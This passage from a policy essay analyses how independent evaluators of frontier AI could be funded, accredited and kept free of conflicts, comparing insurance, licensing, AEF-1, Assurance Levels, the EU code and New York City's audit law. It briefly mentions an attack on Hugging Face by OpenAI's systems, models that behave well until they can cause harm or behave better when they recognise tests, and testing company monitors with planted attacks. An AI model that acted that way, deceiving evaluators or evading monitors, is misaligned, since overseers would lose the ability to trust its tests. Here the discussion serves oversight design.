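Suppose a safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society $8 billion a year on average, but the insurer only $5 million. Even if the insurer passed on all of its saving, the developer would lose money by installing the safeguard. Halving a 10% chance of a $200 million data breach would save the insurer $10 million, twice as much as halving the chance of the catastrophe.

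The insurer would also be slow to discover a mistake. If it put the annual chance of the disaster at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, it would charge a tenth of the right price and still have about a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim.

Weil concedes that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and argues that the law should therefore also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Weil would keep some public oversight and suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, much as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award heavy damages after near misses, so that a company would pay for the disaster it had risked.

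Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses reduce the chance of a catastrophe, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Better containment would have helped there and would also help in a much worse case. This is less reassuring for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm, because the insurer would get no early warning from small claims.

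Insurance therefore looks better than licensing alone for everyday harms such as data breaches and faulty software. For catastrophes, both plans rely on the government to oversee whoever does the checking. The two plans could also be combined, and Weil thinks a fairly small amendment to the FRONTIER Act would do it.

### Government institutes

Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and the public can at least vote out the politicians who control the institutes' budgets. But those politicians may want a particular result. The ministers responsible for an institute are often also responsible for attracting AI investment. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, it presented a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

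The American institute changed even more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The next month, the White House told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. That autumn the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, but an evaluator whose political superiors want American companies to win will find it easier to publish unfavourable results about a Chinese model than about an American one.

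Licensing doesn't avoid this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would grant and revoke verifiers' licences. A verifier could then have two reasons to be lenient with a politically favoured company, because the company would pay it and the company's allies might control its licence. A fixed term for the under secretary and a budget set several years ahead would help, but politicians can weaken such protections later, as the recent history of the American audit inspectorate shows.

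### Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Donations let evaluators refuse developers' fees and do work that no company would pay for. But many of the people who care most about AI safety invested early in AI companies or worked for them. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Gyges traced part of METR's money to a philanthropy whose main funders had also invested in Anthropic. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars. If some of that money goes to AI evaluators, people who got rich from Anthropic will be paying for its evaluation.

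Anthropic's IPO on 19 November made these holdings much easier to value. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the shares were offered at $83 and rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

If a foundation held shares worth $1 billion at the offer price, they would therefore have been worth less within a week and about $1.45 billion on 4 December. If an evaluator's report then lowered the price by 2%, the foundation's shares would lose $29 million in value, which could easily be more than it gave the evaluator. A donor who plans to give everything away has no personal profit to protect, but may still worry about having less money for other causes.

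There is little evidence yet that this has influenced anyone. METR published its worrying assessment of Anthropic about two weeks before the flotation, and investors still bought a record amount of shares. This suggests that METR was willing to publish at an awkward time and that one critical report may not cost shareholders much. But a report that a model had caused serious harm, or that the company had hidden something, could have a much larger effect. The flotation is also too recent to show whether donors will change what they fund.

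The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would not cover this conflict, because they apply to an evaluator's ties to the company but not ties to the company's shareholders. The simplest remedy is for the foundation to sell its shares. A flotation makes this possible, though early shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling. Until then, a donor could provide several years of funding in advance and give up any say over which companies the evaluator examines. The evaluator could also publish how much of its income comes from people with large holdings in the companies it assesses.

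### What the company still controls

A developer that no longer pays or chooses its evaluator can still decide what the evaluator sees. Even if a levy gave METR a secure income for ten years, METR would still need permission to examine an unreleased model. A board could assign Apollo to OpenAI at random, but that wouldn't determine whether Apollo may read internal messages. An insurer has somewhat more power because it can refuse to cover a company that withholds information, but the refusal only matters if the law requires coverage and no other insurer would accept less information.

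Gujarat had this problem even though its audits were compulsory. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. India's 2025 rules go further and give auditors the right to enter premises, take samples and see relevant documents, at least when the government has assigned the audit.

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar right for AI verifiers. Developers would have to give them prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum daily penalty would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. The bill would also let the attorney general ask for a court order, which would be a more serious threat. But the verifier would be entitled only to what was "reasonably necessary" for its work, and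 a developer that wanted to hide something could spend months arguing over what that meant.

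## Standards, accreditation and oversight for AI evaluators

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, neither the criteria nor the institutions needed to accredit AI evaluators exist yet.

American states have begun to fill the gap, but unevenly. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by people who are "competent" and "financially independent" of AI companies, but its law doesn't say who decides which auditors qualify. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026 after an earlier version failed, lets a state agency designate evaluators who can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation is due by 2028, and developers don't have to use the designated evaluators. A second California law, AB 1405, requires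 AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

For at least the next year, then, evaluators and their clients will mostly choose for themselves which rules to follow.

### AEF-1 clause by clause

AEF-1 is a set of rules that evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators use to report on themselves, but nobody has the power to punish them for a wrong answer.

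The central clause requires that the developer did not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". On a plain reading, an ordinary fee isn't control, so an evaluator can charge the developer and still meet this condition. The clause sets no maximum share of income. An evaluator that earned 80% of its revenue from one developer could argue that it still controlled its own affairs, although British rules would stop a financial auditor from taking a listed client that provided 10% of its revenue.

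The clause also covers only the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without violating the clause, although a separate one would require the evaluator to disclose any shares OpenAI owned in it.

The rules on conflicts of interest require evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. People who directly own shares in the company, or whose immediate family do, should not take part. The rules also include specific questions, but the one on employment is only about current jobs, so it did not cover the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic.

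Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical case to show what the specific questions miss. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister, who still works there, offers him a job at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this. The general duty should lead an evaluator who takes it seriously to disclose it, and METR did disclose its evaluator's job talks. But a checklist exists partly for people who don't want to think about the general duty. One sentence could extend the employment question to the previous four years and to current job talks.

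AEF-1 also sets conditions for access. Its drafters report that developers have limited what evaluators learn about a model and demanded results within very short deadlines. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites AEF-1 when it lists what an evaluator may need, including a system's intermediate states, which can cover the reasoning a model produces before it answers. An evaluator can point to a written minimum when negotiating with a developer, but the developer doesn't have to accept it.

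For publication, readers mostly have to rely on disclosure. METR published its AEF-1 answers with its assessment of Anthropic, from which Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. An evaluator can therefore complete the checklist even when its report is heavily redacted. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further in its September 2026 letter. It wants evaluators to keep full editorial control, and companies to let them say where they disagree with company staff or with one another. It also asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations, which would make evaluator shopping harder as long as all of them could publish.

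### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much checking lies behind a report. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

1. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. This is the best of current practice.
2. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
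3. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted in examining the company's systems and processes.
4. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusion.

The paper recommends that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon move up to AAL-2. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels, which would require new technology and more access. The Decoder reports that the paper calls AAL-4 "treaty-grade", meaning countries could base an international agreement on it.

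An example with invented numbers shows why the levels depend so much on trust in the company. Suppose that one company in five has a serious flaw, and that an auditor with complete records finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 4.8%. If one flawed company in four successfully hides the evidence, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 9.1%. Even an auditor who never missed anything in the records provided could lower it only to about 5.9%, which is still higher than the 4.8% that the less accurate auditor reached with complete records.

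The levels would stop a two-week test of one model from passing for an audit of a whole company. But they don't measure independence. An evaluator with excellent access could reach AAL-2 and still depend on the company for most of its income.

Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a company replaced the monitoring system an auditor had tested, for example, it could no longer cite the result.

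Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators that the scheme would govern, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every proposal.

### Who would accredit and inspect the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose two new institutions. The evaluation community would set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are. This needs no legislation and could start immediately.

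*Key Institutional Considerations* describes how such oversight might work. A designation body would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work, so an evaluator approved to judge AI tutors could not automatically assess a model's hacking ability. The body would then review some evaluations chosen at random, some that were especially important and some that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept an evaluation, require corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures could not take new work while the body reconsidered the evaluator's status. The designation body would do no evaluations itself.

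Individual evaluators would have to pass proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. The organisers could mix some tests into ordinary work without telling evaluators which cases were real. Suppose an evaluator examines 20 systems with planted flaws and must find at least 14. An evaluator who normally finds 80% of such flaws would pass about 91% of the time, and one who finds half would pass about 6% of the time, so 20 cases are enough to separate a good evaluator from a poor one. But the planted flaws would have to resemble the ones that matter, and the organisers couldn't include dangers that the field hasn't thought of.

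The same paper also proposes that developers no longer choose their evaluators. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees, assign evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they concluded. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company could not get a clean report by refusing access. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limits, and the designation body would get the full report.

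The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a related proposal for accreditation and funding. Giving both jobs to one institution would be simpler, but that institution would have great power over a few small evaluators. An evaluator that displeased it could lose its licence and its income together. Governing the two functions separately would help, even if they shared an office.

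None of these bodies exists. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the state's attorney general revoke a voluntary licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Revocation matters more than the original licence because an evaluator's next big contract can change its independence.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the most developed requirement now in force for outside evaluation of frontier models. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the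 Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the safety chapter, a developer must test a model itself and also bring in qualified outside evaluators. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office and share any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators control the publication of their findings. On paper, these terms are better than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors.

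A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search, so a developer that searched this way and found every applicant unqualified would have complied. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it leaves developers with little reason to help the field grow.

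The code doesn't contain a detailed qualification scheme. Without an accreditation body, the developer first judges whether an evaluator qualifies, and the AI Office can question that judgement afterwards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

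The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission examine a model's weights, internal states and the infrastructure that runs it, with every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Evaluators acting for the Commission would then have a legal right to access that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far given voluntarily.

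### Schemes from industry and the British government

Evaluators' clients have written guidance too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods, or add expertise the developer lacks. It recommends good documentation, relevant expertise and tight security, as well as repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, where small errors matter most.

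But the guidance leaves the balance of power unchanged. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how much to involve them, and should provide "only the minimum information necessary". Some assessments it groups under third-party work can even involve the developer's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. The guidance has no rules on fees, job moves or who controls publication. However, the forum presents it as a description of its members' current and emerging practice, not as a standard, and calls for accreditation to identify qualified assessors.

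The insurance start-up AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and now offers it together with the AICPA, the American accountants' body responsible for SOC 2. An insurer has a reason to want accurate certificates because it pays if an insured agent causes damage. But it also wants to sell policies, and a certificate that few companies could get would bring it few customers. AIUC-1 is aimed mainly at businesses that sell or use agents. It would give them much more information about whether a customer-service agent leaks data than about what might go wrong inside the company that trained the underlying model.

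The world of AI standards is small. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and co-wrote the Assurance Levels paper. These ties are public, but they show how hard it will be to find an accreditor without links to the people it accredits.

Assurance firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN favour published standards and accredited assessors. They sell audits against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so such rules would bring them work. Unlike frontier evaluators, these firms already have outside oversight, because national accreditation bodies assess certifiers of management systems and watch some of their audits. ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for those who certify AI management. Under the general rules for certifiers of management systems, a firm that has advised a client on its management system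 normally has to wait two years before certifying it. AI evaluators could adopt that rule now. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers much less than a safety audit, though. It shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but a company can follow its process carefully and still build a dangerous model.

Britain plans to start by setting voluntary standards for the people who do AI assurance. In September 2025 its government published a plan for third-party AI assurance, which ranges from testing hiring software to checking frontier models. The government promised to convene professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a description of the skills an assurer needs. These could later support professional certification or a register. The government thought it too early to accredit firms because the technical standards were immature. It also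 announced an £11 million fund for better assurance methods. The plan gives nobody the power to stop an unqualified person from selling AI assurance, a weakness that British management consulting never overcame.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The employer or the tool's seller chooses and pays the auditor.

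The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that published this result would have complied, even though American employment regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The city's rules also define independence. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or seller, or have a financial interest in either. Like AEF-1's employment question, the employment rule doesn't cover a job that ended the week before the audit or begins the week after.

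*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used the tools it covers. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether their own tools do. An employer can therefore say that a human makes the final choice and post nothing. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which outsiders can't distinguish a company that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

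The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters never reached the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

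Independence rules could do little in this market, because most employers never showed anyone an audit. Illinois has avoided part of the problem by applying its law to large frontier developers, who are easy to identify. But an annual audit would still be of little use if the developer could define difficult systems out of the audit's scope, no result counted as a failure, and officials waited for complaints from people who can't see inside the company.

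### What each scheme would prevent

The table compares what the schemes do about the main ways that a client can influence an evaluator.

| Scheme | Who enforces it | Evaluator shopping | Fee dependence | Client's control of publication | Movement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Nobody; evaluators report on themselves | No clear limit | Bars financial control by the client, but the clause sets no cap on income | Relies on disclosure | Asks about current jobs only |
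| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | A new non-profit inspector | Standard terms to prevent it | Disclosure, with other ways of paying to be explored | Standard reports, with redactions allowed | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Proposed pooled fund | A designation body | The fund assigns the evaluator | The fund pays | A public statement every time | Reviews of evaluators' conflict controls |
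| Frontier Model Forum practices | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AIUC and the accounting profession | Published criteria leave less to gain from it | The client pays | The client usually decides who sees a SOC 2 report | Accountants' ethics rules cover SOC 2 work |
| British plan | Nobody yet | No | Left to the planned code of ethics | No | Left to the planned code of ethics |
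| EU code of practice | The AI Office, through the AI Act | The developer must explain its choice | Bars financial dependence | The evaluator keeps control, subject to confidentiality | No fixed cooling-off period |
| New York City's law | A city department | No | Bars a financial interest, but the client pays | The employer must post a summary | Bars employment during the audit only |

Existing schemes do the most to limit evaluators' financial dependence on developers and the least to limit evaluators taking jobs with them. This is odd, because a cooling-off rule needs no new institution and no agreement about how to test a model. Developers could write one into their contracts now. Contracts could also include terms for rotating evaluators and storing their notes, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests. A developer that controls those notes can make an evaluator's work harder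 for anyone else to check later.

### Is the science too young?

In October 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, based on its experience of testing. It thought evaluations could encourage developers to improve safety, but that the science was too new for them to certify with confidence that a system was safe.

If a model behaves safely in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only if the tests resembled real use and the model didn't behave better because it recognised them.

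The institute's position doesn't seem to have changed much. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes, including Britain's, produced its first guide to good practice for third-party evaluators. UK AISI describes contributions from other members on how much information evaluators should share and what to test first when time and computing power are short. The advice is meant to help evaluators do evaluations well, and it doesn't make those evaluations safety certificates. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found many open questions about the state of the science.

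The objection is convincing against a certificate that calls a model safe, but much weaker against rules for evaluators. Checking whether an evaluator owns shares in its client, kept its records or published every test it had planned does not require a mature science of AI risk. Proficiency tests can also show whether evaluators find known flaws. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes starting with what can be verified now, such as expertise and quality control, and requiring particular test methods only after researchers have validated them.

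An evaluator can also judge a claim narrower than "this model is safe". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. For instance, an evaluator could already test a claim about how many planted attacks a company's monitors catch. Developers may choose claims they know they can meet, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

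People may still read more into accreditation than it means. A buyer who sees that an accredited evaluator has tested a model may take this as approval of the model. Evaluators could reduce the confusion by listing, next to each conclusion, the questions for which no reliable test exists.

### Standards as box-ticking

A standard can make evaluators worse if they do only what it lists. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that evaluation could become a commodity, with checklists replacing scientific work. The Center for Democracy and Technology fears that a badly designed system would overlook the most consequential risks and the harms that affect people most. New York's law is a fair example of these problems. Its auditors could calculate every ratio correctly without asking whether the tool picked people who were good at the job or worked for applicants with disabilities.

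Fixed tests have a further problem in AI, because developers can train their models on them. Leaving everything to the evaluator's judgement isn't the answer either, because an unconscious preference for the client affects evaluations mainly through judgement.

A good standard could specify who may do the evaluation, what the evaluator must disclose, what counts as a serious failure and how to report the results. It would leave the evaluator to choose the detailed tests, keep some of them secret and follow up anything unexpected. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests recording the plan before testing starts, then reporting planned and exploratory tests separately. Readers could then see whether a reassuring result came from a test the evaluator had committed to or one added later.

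Inspectors can also discourage box-ticking, but only if they examine the evaluator's work. Merely confirming that the evaluator had completed the AEF-1 checklist would be more box-ticking. Inspectors would learn much more by repeating a few of the tests or asking why the evaluator had ignored a strange result.

Even conscientious evaluators may avoid awkward questions if they could be sued for asking them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that called for legal protection for evaluators and more standardized practices. Brundage and colleagues would give this protection only to auditors who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't shield careless ones.

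### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

Many qualified evaluators have worked at frontier companies, so the strictest conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people who know where a company's problems are likely to be. A former OpenAI engineer may quickly spot a problem that an outsider would miss even with much more time.

How many qualified evaluators a rule on recent employment excludes depends on how it is written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are qualified, and that 60 of them left one of six developers in the past two years, ten from each. Barring those 60 from evaluating their recent employer would leave 90 people available for each developer, while barring them from evaluating any developer would leave only 40. The narrower rule addresses old loyalties and the wish to defend one's own work while excluding relatively few people. It wouldn't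 catch someone who still owned shares in a competitor, so evaluators would need a separate rule for that.

Shortages in particular subjects don't show up in the average. If only four people understood a certain kind of training run and three of them had just left OpenAI, even the milder rule would leave only one person to examine OpenAI's runs. Looser rules would also worsen another problem with the small pool. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites concern that evaluators and company staff think alike about risk and could form an intellectual "monoculture". More former insiders would add knowledge, but they might also share the same blind spots. Evaluators could recruit from cybersecurity, medicine and accident investigation, and pair these recruits with AI specialists.

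Medicine offers a workable compromise. According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under discussion take part, but not vote on the affected recommendations. Recent company staff could similarly help an AI evaluation team by explaining how the systems work, suggesting where to look and checking the report for technical mistakes. Other people would decide which tests to run, what counts as a failure and what to conclude.

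The report would name these specialists, their former employer and the work they did for the evaluation. It should also say whether the team rejected any of their advice on an important point, because an adviser without a vote can still steer a team that knows much less. Anyone who still holds shares in the company, or is discussing a job there, should stay out of the evaluation. If the team has nobody else to consult, it can interview that person as it would any other company witness.
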